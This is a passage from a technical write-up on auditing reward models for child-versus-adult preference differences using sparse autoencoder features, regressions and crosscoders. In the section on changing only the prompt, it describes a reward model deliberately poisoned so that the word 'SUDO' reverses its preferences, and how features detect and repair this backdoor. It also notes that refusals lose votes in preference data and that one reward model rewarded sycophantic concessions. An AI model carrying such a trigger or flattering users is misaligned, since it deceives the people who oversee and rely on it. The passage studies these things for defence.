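Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count, and $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice among pairs with the same difference in length. Controlling for length keeps a feature from looking like a preference only because it occurs in long answers. For a child audience, it could also hide part of what the auditor wants to find, because brevity is part of what makes the short bleach answer suitable. Fitting the regression with and without $\ell_\Delta$ would show how much of an audience difference is a difference in length.

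### How well the features predict choices

Across five datasets (LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM and one from Reddit), the sparse features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. Since 0.5 is chance, the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's gain over chance. This share was 93% on LMArena, where website visitors vote between two models' answers, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Some of the remaining gain may depend on the question, which the embeddings leave out. Adding terms that combine question and answer to a regression on the full embeddings barely helped on average, but it raised the AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674. Leaving out the question matters for an audience audit because the prompt is usually where the audience is stated.

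The features also match some of the reasons annotators give. For 5,000 comparisons in Community Alignment, a language model checked the annotator's written explanation against the four features active on that comparison. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

Several preferences reverse from one dataset to another. To compare them, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same list of properties in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped a good deal on LMArena but hurt more than any other listed property on PRISM. The features from the separate autoencoders also show opposite preferences on safety. LMArena users were 31 percentage points less likely to choose an answer that refused the request,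 whereas HH-RLHF's annotators were 14 points less likely to choose one that went along with a violent or illegal request.

Different tastes among the audiences are only one possible explanation for these differences, because the datasets also differ in their questions, in their instructions to annotators and in who or what wrote the answers (people wrote the ones on Reddit). Any of these factors could reverse a preference. If a developer took the adult comparisons from LMArena and the child comparisons from HH-RLHF, the resulting reward could look well conditioned on audience when it had mostly learned which dataset a question resembled.

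### Differences between annotators

A comparison within one dataset avoids some of these problems. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could give every annotator $a$ their own coefficient for each feature:

$$P(y_A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_{j,a} z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta), \qquad \beta_{j,a} \sim N(\beta_j, \tau_j^2).$$

This is a random-slopes model. The average annotator has slope $\beta_j$, and $\tau_j$ is the spread of the individual slopes around it. The spread is estimated by fitting a regression for each annotator and measuring how much the slopes vary beyond the error in each fit. It is useful because an average near zero could mean either that nobody cares about the property or that half the annotators like it and half dislike it.

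The largest spread, 0.42, was for answers written in paragraphs instead of lists. The next largest was 0.22. Most annotators disliked paragraphs, with an average slope of −0.37. A normal distribution with that mean and spread has about 19% of its slopes above zero, close to Movva and colleagues' estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

They then personalised this one feature. Starting from a model fitted to the less active annotators, they used up to 16 conversations from each more active annotator to adjust only that person's slope for paragraphs. AUC on the person's remaining conversations rose by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, like the one Eldagla and colleagues found from modelling individual users on the same dataset. But an average gain can hide a larger one for the minority who like paragraphs. Changing one named feature at a time also lets a developer adapt the format of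 answers to the user without adapting the answers' politics.

### Age, country and politics

For groups, Movva and colleagues compare two regressions, one with a single slope for everybody and one that adds an offset $\delta_{j,g}$ for each group $g$. A likelihood-ratio test then checks whether the offsets improve the fit by more than chance would. These are the results for Community Alignment, after correction for the number of features tested:

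| Annotators grouped by | Features that differ | Clearest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | Paragraphs instead of lists ($p = 1.8 \times 10^{-7}$) |
| Country | 5 | Prose without an outline or letter template ($p = 1.9 \times 10^{-10}$) |
| Education | 4 | Paragraphs instead of lists ($p = 1.1 \times 10^{-8}$) |
| Gender | 2 | Paragraphs instead of lists ($p = 5.1 \times 10^{-6}$) |
| Politics | 5 | Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details ($p = 1.4 \times 10^{-13}$) |

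The published results give only $p$-values, so they don't show which age group likes paragraphs more, or by how much. With enough comparisons, even a tiny difference can have a very small $p$-value. The groupings also overlap, so if older annotators in the sample had less education, for example, the same difference could appear under both age and education.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, dealt with the overlap between age, ethnicity and politics by estimating their effects together. They had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two anonymous models at once and choose between them. Age mattered most. A model's rank among the 28 tested differed by 2.8 places on average between an age group and the whole sample, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those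 aged 55 and over. Models differ in many ways, so the rankings don't identify which properties of the answers the age groups disagree about. Petrova and colleagues released their data, and running the sparse-autoencoder analysis on it would be a natural next step.

The youngest people in that study were 18, so it is at best indirect evidence about children. There is a further gap between these studies and an audience-conditioned reward. Their groups consist of the people choosing, whereas the audience is whoever the answer is for. Children might well choose the answer with the most exciting chemistry. A developer who wants answers that suit children will probably ask adults to choose on their behalf, and the group variable should then be the audience stated in the task. With $c = 1$ for a child and 0 for an adult, the regression becomes

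$$P(y_A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma\big(\alpha + (\beta_j + \delta_j c)\,z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta\big),$$

and $\delta_j$ estimates how much feature $j$ contributes to the audience interaction.

### Learning the groups along with the reward

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, look for structure of this kind while training the reward. Theirs is a mixture of experts, meaning several small scoring functions and a router that decides how much each one counts:

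$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, r_k(x,y).$$

Each expert $r_k$ is one linear layer on top of a frozen reward model, and the router takes the prompt $x$ and produces weights $\pi_k(x)$ that sum to one. With ordinary training, the router weights all the experts almost equally and none specialises. Wang and colleagues therefore add three penalties. The first penalises spreading weight over many experts on a single prompt, the second penalises relying on the same few experts for every prompt, and the third penalises correlation between the experts' preferences.

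They tried this on Reddit questions from four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) without giving the model the category labels. Among the 50 test questions on which each expert had the most weight, 84.8% belonged to the expert's main category, compared with 60.8% without the penalties. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

Separate experts are also easier to recombine. To fit a new preference, such as one for humour or scientific rigour, Wang and colleagues freeze the experts and retrain only the router on 50 comparisons. Average accuracy on seven such preferences rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, compared with a rise of 9.6 points to 53.5% without the penalties. But the advantage depends on the original training data. When they trained on LMArena instead, the two versions reached 79.2% and 78.7%. They also trained policies on the adapted rewards for creativity and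 scientific rigour. A language model judge preferred each to a policy trained on the unadapted reward, by 53.0% to 45.5% and 52.0% to 44.5%, but with 200 test questions each gap could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues' Reasonable Preference Reversal dataset is an especially useful template for an audience audit. Each pair of answers comes with two criteria that rank them in opposite orders. Child and adult labels on the two bleach answers would have the same form, and a reward could not fit such data without an interaction. Wang and colleagues trained on these pairs with the criterion written in the prompt, then removed it and gave all the weight to the expert most associated with that criterion. This corrected over 60% of the choices that the reward got wrong without the expert. However, the router's input doesn't include the answers, so an expert's description describes only the prompts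 it handles. An expert labelled "questions from children" might reward simple wording, refusals or something else.

### What a group difference leaves open

Answers in Community Alignment that emphasise environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, and the size of the effect varied with annotators' country and politics. Annotators were probably rejecting answers that strayed from the question. When someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the planet's sake. Someone else wanted help building a first website and got advice on hosting powered by renewable energy. Widespread indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

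A reward trained on these choices might still learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it. The difference between political groups also has several possible explanations. Annotators on one side may dislike the topic more, be less patient with digressions, or have asked different questions, since annotators started their own conversations.

The same doubts would apply to a feature that separates children's comparisons from adults'. If short answers win more often for children, the reason may be that children ask simpler questions. Annotators could rule that out by judging the same pair of answers twice, once for a child and once for an adult. This would not separate properties that occur together in the answers. If every short answer also says "ask a grown-up", the developer cannot tell from the choices whether the length or the phrase made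 it suitable, and would need short answers without the phrase and long answers with it.

### Whether the distinction survives training

Patterns in the preference data can change what a reward model prefers, and an experiment by Movva and colleagues gives causal evidence of this. They took the 1,000 LMArena pairs on which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%.

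Preference data predicts a model's changes less well when those changes apply only to some prompts. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used sparse features of a preference dataset called Dolci to forecast how DPO would change an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained the model to test the forecasts. The forecasts explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes for features of the answers across the whole dataset ($R^2 = 0.9$), but 58% for changes tied to a particular kind of prompt. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that many kinds of prompt are too rare, often about 0.1% of the data, to change the model noticeably. Audience distinctions are also tied to the prompt, so a dataset with a handful of children's questions may contain a clear difference that the policy never learns.

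The opposite failure is also possible. A style that the data reward only for children could spread to the model's answers for adults if the model doesn't connect it with the audience. Bhalla and colleagues saw a similar spread in another experiment, where they rewrote the training answers to 5% of prompts to mention goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in half its answers to a standard set of test questions.

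A reward that ignores the audience will lose the distinction between groups even if the data contain many examples of it. Under the invented bleach scores from earlier, the short answer is preferred 88% of the time for a child and 27% for an adult. If 90% of the comparisons are for adults, the short answer wins 33% of all comparisons, and a single reward fitted to them scores it 0.7 points below the other answer for both audiences. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes this as a fairness failure, because a group's influence on the reward depends on how much data it supplies.

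Finally, a reward model's preferences depend partly on its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models trained from different base models, with identical data and settings, had different biases. If a base model already associates children with refusals, a reward model trained from it could favour refusing a child even though no pair in the data included a refusal.

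## Reading audience preferences from a reward model's sparse features

A reward model can inherit preferences from its base model, so an auditor who has read all the training data still needs to inspect the reward model itself. This is simpler than inspecting a policy, because each sparse feature at the last layer raises or lowers a single score through the reward direction. However, a feature for "the user is a child" can raise the score a lot without changing which answer the model prefers. To find which features make the preference differ between audiences, the auditor has to compare each feature's effect on the scores of two answers for two audiences.

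### The score as a sum of features

In Nadaf's decomposition, the score is approximately a constant plus each feature's activation $z_i$ times its reward alignment, $\alpha_i = w_r^\top d_i$. For two answers to one question the constant cancels, and including the reconstruction error $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$ makes the sum exact:

$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \sum_i \alpha_i\big(z_i(y_1) - z_i(y_2)\big) + w_r^\top(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2).$$

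Suppose the reward model scores the short bleach answer 2 points higher than the full one, and the features account for 1.3 of those points. The other 0.7 comes from the error, which feature descriptions can't explain. An auditor should therefore report how much of the difference the features account for.

Sparse features sometimes explain only part of a reward model's preference. An early blog post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, describes autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on six layers of a seven-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that needlessly told the user "you're right, I'm wrong". Switching off the three features most responsible lowered those scores, but not to the level of the plain answer. Features for repeated text and web addresses also explained only part of the difference in scores.

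An auditor can read $\alpha_i$ as points per unit of a feature only if several conditions hold. The dictionary directions should all have the same length, because doubling $d_i$ and halving $z_i$ doubles the alignment without changing their product. Nadaf's library rescales every direction to length one.

The autoencoder also has to be near the end of the network. Nadaf projected each layer's activation onto the reward direction for about 695 pairs of answers. In the Skywork reward model, the preferred answer's lead reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, a reward model that scores 19 objectives and weights them according to the prompt, this happened between 64% and 78% of the way through. Later layers do a lot of further computation on a feature from the middle of the network, so its inner product with $w_r$ is a poor guide to the final score.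 But the autoencoders in the blog post were generally worse in the later layers, and the one nearest the output left a very high share of the variance unexplained. This was a single older model, but an auditor may have to choose between a late layer, where the inner product better reflects the final score, and an earlier one, where the autoencoder is more accurate.

Most reward models rescale the activation before applying the last weights, roughly by dividing it by its own size. A feature that makes the activation larger therefore shrinks the contribution of every other feature. Nadaf treats this step as part of $w_r$, which is convenient but inexact. Training the autoencoder on the rescaled activation would avoid the problem.

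Even then, removing a feature may change the score by a different amount than the feature's term in the sum, as Nadaf found for whole components of the network. The library includes code for the sparse decomposition, but Nadaf had not yet run it on a reward model and lists this as the next experiment. That experiment would measure, among other things, whether a few features account for most of the reward.

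### When a child feature changes no preference

As the bleach example showed, adding the same number of points to every answer for a child changes no preference. No published study appears to have turned this into a test for audiences, so the test below is a proposal, derived from the Bradley–Terry formula and the usual training objective. Nobody seems to have tried it on a real model.

Any reward that depends on the audience splits into three parts:

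$$r(x,y,a) = u(x,a) + v(x,y) + m(x,y,a).$$

The audience term $u$ is added to the score of every answer to the question when the audience is $a$. The answer term $v$ is the same for every audience, and the interaction $m$ is the remainder. To make the split unique, we define $v$ as the answer's average score over the audiences and $u$ as the audience's average score minus the overall average.

With the invented bleach scores, the short answer averages 1.75 and the full answer 1.25. Both audiences average 1.5, so $u$ is zero. For the child, $m$ is +0.75 for the short answer and −0.75 for the full one. For the adult, the signs are reversed. The interaction therefore puts the short answer 1.5 points ahead for the child and 1.5 points behind for the adult, and the difference is the three-point audience interaction from before. Adding five points to every answer for a child would change $u$ and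 $v$ but not $m$.

Reward models learn from differences between answers to the same prompt. For a fixed audience,

$$r(x,y_1,a) - r(x,y_2,a) = v(x,y_1) - v(x,y_2) + m(x,y_1,a) - m(x,y_2,a),$$

and $u$ has gone. The Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choices is the same whatever $u$ is, so the comparisons contain no evidence about its value. A large reward alignment for a "child" feature may be left over from the base model, or a side effect of training weights that also serve other purposes.

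The audience term disappears again when the policy trains against the reward. With the three parts written out, the formula for the best policy becomes

$$\pi(y \mid x,a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,a)\, e^{(u+v+m)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x,a)\, e^{(u+v'+m')/\beta}},$$

where $v'$ and $m'$ are the values for the answer $y'$. The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels.

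Wiliński and colleagues used the GRPO algorithm for PARED. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward, so a bonus shared by all the answers cancels out even before the policy changes.

The data do contain evidence about $u$ if annotators compare an answer written for a child with one written for an adult, or rate answers on an absolute scale. A reward model that must infer the audience may also use cues in the answer. The words "fetch a grown-up" could make a child feature more active on the short bleach answer than on the full one, and the feature would then affect the comparison. An auditor should therefore measure the feature on both answers, even if its description mentions only the user.

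### A score for each feature

Write $\Delta z_i^{a} = z_i(x,y_1,a) - z_i(x,y_2,a)$ for the difference in feature $i$ between two answers when the audience is $a$. With one linear reward head for everybody, the feature's audience-interaction score is

$$S_i = \alpha_i\big(\Delta z_i^{\text{child}} - \Delta z_i^{\text{adult}}\big).$$

The score $S_i$ takes the difference between the two answers for each audience, then the difference between those two results. The sum of all the $S_i$, plus the same difference of differences for the error term, equals the reward's audience interaction. A feature scores zero if the reward ignores it, if it is equally active on both answers, or if it separates the answers by the same amount for both audiences.

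In a toy example, the reward has three features and no reconstruction error. One feature marks the child label and adds 1.0 to both answers. A general safety feature adds 0.8 to the safer answer for every user, and a child-safety feature adds 0.9 to the safer answer only when the user is a child.

| Feature | Child, safer answer | Child, other answer | Adult, safer answer | Adult, other answer | $S_i$ |
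|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child label | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General safety | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Child safety | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |

The safer answer scores 1.7 points higher than the other answer for children and 0.8 points higher for adults, so the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring it is 85% for children and 69% for adults. Only the child-safety feature explains this difference between audiences. Yet the child label contributes the most to any single score, and it accounts for 1.0 of the 1.45 points by which answers for children outscore answers for adults on average.

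The same preferences could arise without a child-safety feature. If the general safety feature added 1.7 to the safer answer for children and 0.8 for adults, its $S_i$ would be 0.9. Its description might be "careful advice about dangers", so an auditor who searched the descriptions for "child" would find the harmless label and miss the feature that produces the preferences.

On real data the auditor would average $S_i$ over many pairs, with the answer written for a child always as $y_1$ and the one written for an adult as $y_2$. If the order varied, positive and negative scores would cancel. Some features may still have positive scores on one topic and negative scores on another, so the average absolute value of $S_i$ is worth reporting too. The auditor also needs a baseline, because almost any change to a prompt will alter some activations. Replacing "the user is a child" with something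 irrelevant, such as "the user has brown hair", would show how large the scores get by chance.

### Rewards with a separate head for each audience

If each audience has its own reward direction $w_a$, a feature also has a separate alignment for each, $\alpha_i^{a} = w_a^\top d_i$. The score becomes

$$S_i = \alpha_i^{\text{child}}\,\Delta z_i^{\text{child}} - \alpha_i^{\text{adult}}\,\Delta z_i^{\text{adult}}.$$

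When the network computes its activations without the audience as an input, the two $\Delta z_i$ are equal and the formula reduces to $(\alpha_i^{\text{child}} - \alpha_i^{\text{adult}})\,\Delta z_i$. An ordinary feature such as "uses short sentences" can then produce the whole interaction, because only the child's head rewards it.

The mixture of experts that Wang and colleagues trained also fits this form. When a prompt names the audience, the effective direction is $\sum_k \pi_k(x,a)\,w_k$, where the $\pi_k$ are the router's weights. The auditor should compute this direction separately for the child's prompt and the adult's. Nadaf's library uses the plain average of ArmoRM's 19 objectives as the default direction, though Nadaf warns that the true direction varies with the prompt. The average would be a particularly bad choice for an audience audit because it is the same for every audience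 and therefore hides any interaction that comes from the weighting.

PARED needs more care because its reward is $\log D$, so adding the same bonus to both answers' logits changes the gap between their rewards, though not their ranking. Suppose the totals in the toy table are PARED logits. The safer answer still leads by 1.7 logits for the child and 0.8 for the adult, but its lead in reward is 0.25 for the child and 0.32 for the adult, so the lead is now larger for the adult. Without the child-label feature, the safer answer's lead in reward for the child would be 0.53.

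This could affect the policy. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting policy that writes both answers equally often, the best policy would favour the safer answer by about 12 to 1 for children and 25 to 1 for adults. Removing the label's bonus would raise the odds for children to about 190 to 1. Some versions of GRPO also divide each reward by the spread within its group, which would undo part of the distortion. An auditor of PARED should use the logits to see which answer each audience's reward prefers, and the transformed rewards to see how strongly training encourages that answer.

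### Features that separate chosen from rejected answers

Researchers have used sparse features to study and build ordinary reward models, but none of the studies below tested whether preferences differed between audiences. An audience audit would therefore have to adapt their methods for choosing features.

The most common approach is to look for features that differ between the answers people chose and the ones they rejected. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, did this for safety. They trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons from two safety datasets, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations three quarters of the way through each network. If $H_i^+$ is a feature's total activation on chosen answers and $H_i^-$ its total on rejected ones, the feature's score is

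$$s_i = \frac{H_i^+ - H_i^-}{H_i^+ + H_i^- + C},$$

where $C$ is the average of $H_i^+ + H_i^-$ over all features and keeps rarely active ones from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the highest-scoring features for their relevance to safety, which left 32.

To test these features, Shi and colleagues used them to pick out the comparisons that most clearly favoured safe behaviour. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in these comparisons, which made up 5% of the data, and trained a new reward model. For the smaller model, accuracy on a safety test fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while accuracy on ordinary chat rose slightly from 89.4% to 91.3%. Swapping the answers in randomly chosen comparisons left safety accuracy at 92.8%. Swapping them in comparisons chosen by their gap in reward lowered safety accuracy to 77.7% but also cut chat accuracy to 57.5%. The features therefore identified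 data that mattered specifically for safety. Removing the 4% of comparisons that scored lowest on these features, which may contain labelling mistakes, raised safety accuracy to 94.2%.

If the toy reward's data had equal numbers of pairs for children and adults, and the safer answer were always chosen, this score would be 0.52 for general safety, 0.38 for child safety and 0 for the child label. The label would be correctly excluded, but the scores wouldn't show that only one of the two safety features depends on the audience. If only a tenth of the pairs were for children, the child-safety feature's score would drop to 0.20, and a cutoff might exclude it. Computing the score separately for each audience would help, provided that both audiences' data contain the same questions and answers.

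The autoencoder's training data matters too. Shi and colleagues trained theirs on general web text first and then on the safety data. Without the second stage, swapping the top 0.5% of comparisons lowered safety accuracy only to 91.1%, while the full method lowered it to 83.1%. An autoencoder trained on little text written for children might likewise lack the features needed for an audience audit.

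The top-ranked feature also shows why descriptions should be checked against examples. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, yet its score of +0.59 means it was more active on the chosen answers. Perhaps those answers named the harm but declined to take part in it.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared how often each feature was active on preferred and rejected answers, rather than how strongly. They used published autoencoders for ordinary language models from the Gemma and Llama families. For each task, they picked 128 features more common in preferred answers and 128 more common in rejected ones. They then measured how far each activation extended along the directions of those 256 features and trained a small neural network to turn the measurements into a reward. About 1,000 comparisons were enough for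 each task. With the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy was 94.4% on a safety dataset, 90.2% on adversarial requests and 93.6% on truthfulness.

Random directions did nearly as well, at 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected features cause the preferences, since many sets of directions contain enough information to predict them. An auditor who finds that some "child" features predict children's preferences well should run the same comparison with random directions.

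The small network at the end also means that the reward is no longer a simple sum. A linear head adds the same bonus for the child label to both answers, so the bonus cancels when their rewards are compared. A nonlinear head can combine the label with other directions, for example by counting harmlessness twice when the label is present. The label then changes the preference even though it is equally active on both answers. $S_i$ doesn't apply to this kind of reward model, so the auditor would have to change features and recompute the reward.

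### Building the features into the reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the reconstruction error by making the sparse features part of the reward model. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using about a billion tokens of web text, and discarded all the later layers. The reward is a weighted sum of the features,

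$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

and nothing else. Training on 80,000 comparisons adjusts the weights $w_i$ and the layers below the autoencoder, while the encoder stays frozen. Since the model never reconstructs the activation, the contributions add up to the score exactly, and $w_i$ takes the place of $\alpha_i$ in the audience-interaction score.

The design, called SARM, doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. A version with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model with 7.5 billion. Replacing the trained encoder with random weights of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features helped.

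After the reward model was trained, GPT-4o described each feature based on texts that activated it. A feature for ethical considerations such as privacy and respect had a positive weight, and one for harmful advice had a negative weight. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and barely changed for all other answers, including the rejected answers to the same questions, so the gap between preferred and rejected answers probably grew. A developer could check an audience feature in the same way, but should report the change in this gap for each audience, because a higher average score for answers to children could be just another audience bonus.

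Wang and colleagues object that methods like this one learn the features separately from the reward, so the features may have little to do with preferences. They also object that the weights usually stay fixed across prompts. The first objection applies only partly to SARM, because the layers that feed the encoder do learn from the comparisons. Fixed weights still allow an audience interaction, because a feature can be more active for one audience than for another. But the encoder learned its features from web text, where a combination such as "a safer answer, and the user is a child" may be too rare for the encoder to have learned a feature for it. The interaction would then be spread over many features, and the auditor would find none with a large $S_i$.

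### Changing only the prompt

The closest published match to the audience test is in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a study of small changes that reverse a reward model's preference when they shouldn't. It covers four reward models and uses harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF and truthfulness comparisons from TruthfulQA. Some of the changes paraphrase the answers or append phrases such as a warning that the answer may be misleading. The remaining one adds the word "SUDO" to the prompt of a reward model that other researchers had deliberately trained on 10% poisoned data so that the word would reverse its preferences. This changes only the prompt and leaves the two answers the same, as swapping an audience label does.

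The study measures how a feature's difference between two answers shifts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|z_i(x,y_1) - z_i(x,y_2)\big| - \big|z_i(\tilde x,\tilde y_1) - z_i(\tilde x,\tilde y_2)\big|\,\Big],$$

where the tilde marks the changed text. If only the audience label changed, this would be close to $\Delta z_i^{\text{child}} - \Delta z_i^{\text{adult}}$, but it differs in two ways. It leaves out the reward alignment, so a feature can shift a great deal without affecting the score. And the absolute values discard direction. If a feature favours the short answer by one unit for a child and the full answer by one unit for an adult, the measured shift is zero, although $S_i$ would be at its most informative. An audience audit should keep the signs.

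Sparse features made the planted trigger much easier to detect. On the harmlessness data, a small classifier recognised reversed preferences with 92.7% accuracy when given the differences in sparse features at layer 12, compared with 54.3% when given the raw activations.

To repair the preferences, the researchers ranked features by how much their activation, averaged over both answers, rose, and suppressed those that rose most. This restored 95.1% of the reversed preferences while keeping 95.6% of the normal ones correct. The equivalent repair with raw activations restored 0.8%. Among the toy features, this ranking would put the child label first, because its average activation rises by 1.0 and the child-safety feature's by only 0.45. Suppressing the label at the last layer of a linear reward would change no preference, but suppressing it at layer 12 might, because later layers can still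 combine it with properties of the answers. An auditor therefore shouldn't use the cancellation argument, which applies to features at the last layer, to dismiss a child feature found earlier in the network.

Another difference is that the study treats every reversal as a fault, whereas a reward for children and adults is supposed to reverse some preferences. The auditor therefore has to decide which reversals are appropriate before suppressing any features. That is easier when the unwanted property is known in advance, as in *SteerRM* (2026), which finds and suppresses features related to formatting.

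### Rewriting the answers instead

An auditor who can see the scores but not the activations can rewrite the answers and check how their scores change. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe the property that makes a reward model score one answer above another. For each description, another language model added the property to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The description passed if the lower-scoring answer's score rose and the higher-scoring answer's score fell. Training used descriptions that passed as good examples and those that failed as bad ones.

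He and colleagues tested this on three reward models, with 300 new pairs of answers and three descriptions per pair. The best result was for FsfairX, where 48.4% of the descriptions passed in both directions, compared with 35.6% for descriptions that GPT-4o wrote without such training. Some of the descriptions that failed may have been wrong, and some of the rewrites may have changed other things that affected the reward model's scores.

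Extending the test to audiences requires scoring each answer before and after the rewrite, under both labels. If $y^{+p}$ is the answer with property $p$ added, the quantity of interest is

$$\big[r(x,y^{+p},\text{child}) - r(x,y,\text{child})\big] - \big[r(x,y^{+p},\text{adult}) - r(x,y,\text{adult})\big].$$

For example, the auditor could add "fetch a grown-up" to the full bleach answer. If the answer's score rises by 0.9 for the child and falls by 0.2 for the adult, the phrase contributes 1.1 points to the audience interaction. The rewritten text is identical under both labels, so any accidental change that affects both scores equally cancels out. The audience bonus $u$ cancels too. This method works for a nonlinear reward head and doesn't depend on how well an autoencoder reconstructs its input.

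Rewriting can only test properties that a person or model has already identified, and it cannot show which part of the network produces the effect. Sparse features can help with both problems, and they can reveal side effects of the rewriting. In the discussion below the early blog post, a reader asked whether the features were any better than reading high-scoring answers, guessing what they had in common and editing the text to check. The author replied that an edit can change more than intended. Someone who shortens an answer might also remove its final punctuation, which the reward model may score separately. The feature activations let the auditor check what else changed before concluding that the reward for a child audience favours short answers.

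## Comparing the policy's features before and after training

A reward model's features can show what training encouraged, but not what the policy learned. To find out what the policy learned, an auditor who has a copy of it from before the reward training can run the old and new versions on the same text and see which features changed.

### Learned feedback patterns

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) introduced the comparison of a policy's activations with the feedback it received. In the paper, a "learned feedback pattern" is a change in activations that training causes and that makes the model better at the training task.

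In one experiment, Marks and colleagues rewarded three small models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, for continuing film reviews in positive language. The reward was the sum of word ratings from a published list, which ranged from −4 for the most negative words to +4 for the most positive, so the researchers knew the true feedback for each word. After training, they gave the models sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" as the feedback implicit in the model for "great", and the negative of the distance between "awful" and "okay" as the implicit feedback for "awful". They then trained a linear probe to predict these values from the outputs of sparse autoencoders.

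The probes' predictions correlated only weakly with the ratings in the word list. Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.093 for one model ($p = 0.014$), and 0.042 and 0.023 for the others, which could easily be chance. One model's probe predicted −0.8 for "precious", which is rated +2.7 in the list. The probes were better at predicting the sign, which they got right for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. Errors were larger for words that the trained model seldom wrote. A policy gets little feedback on words it rarely writes, so the models may not have learned the ratings of those words.

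Marks and colleagues also trained models with DPO, either to be helpful and harmless or to be toxic. A probe could then tell positive from negative texts with at least 99.8% accuracy. But the two kinds of text were harmless and harmful rewrites of the same passages, and a model that had received no feedback could probably separate them too. To attribute the probe's accuracy to training, an auditor has to make the same measurement on the model before training.

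### One dictionary for two models

Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each copy of the policy would produce two dictionaries, and feature 2,026 in one would not correspond to feature 2,026 in the other. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note, introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both copies. The standard version, as described by Kassem and colleagues, works as follows.

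1. Run the same text through both models and record their activations, $h^{\text{pre}}$ and $h^{\text{post}}$, at the same layer and token.
2. Multiply each activation by its own encoder matrix and average the results: $u = \tfrac12\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{pre}} h^{\text{pre}} + W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{post}} h^{\text{post}}\big)$.
3. Keep the largest entries and set the rest to zero, which gives the shared sparse code $z$. The usual rule, BatchTopK, picks the largest entries across a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can have more active features than a simple one.
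4. Reconstruct both activations from the same $z$, each with its own decoder: $\hat h^{\text{pre}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{pre}} z$ and $\hat h^{\text{post}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{post}} z$.
5. Adjust all the matrices to reduce the sum of the two reconstruction errors.

Each feature therefore has one strength $z_i$ but two directions, $d_i^{\text{pre}}$ and $d_i^{\text{post}}$. The decoder-norm ratio compares their lengths:

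$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{post}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{pre}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{post}} \rVert}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the feature helps reconstruct only the trained policy, and a ratio near 0 means it helps reconstruct only the original. At 0.5, it contributes equally to both. If the lengths are 0.5 for the original and 1.0 for the trained policy, the ratio is 0.67, which suggests that training amplified an existing feature. The auditor should also check the angle between the two directions, because training can rotate a feature by 90 degrees and still leave the ratio at 0.5.

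The ratio depends only on the decoders, so it can't show which model determined the feature's strength. *fmxcoders*, a study of crosscoders that span the layers of a single model, reports that decoder lengths were spread evenly across layers, even though only one or two layers on average drove each feature's activation. Similarly, a feature with a ratio of 0.5 in a two-model crosscoder might get its strength almost entirely from the original policy.

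### How a standard crosscoder goes wrong

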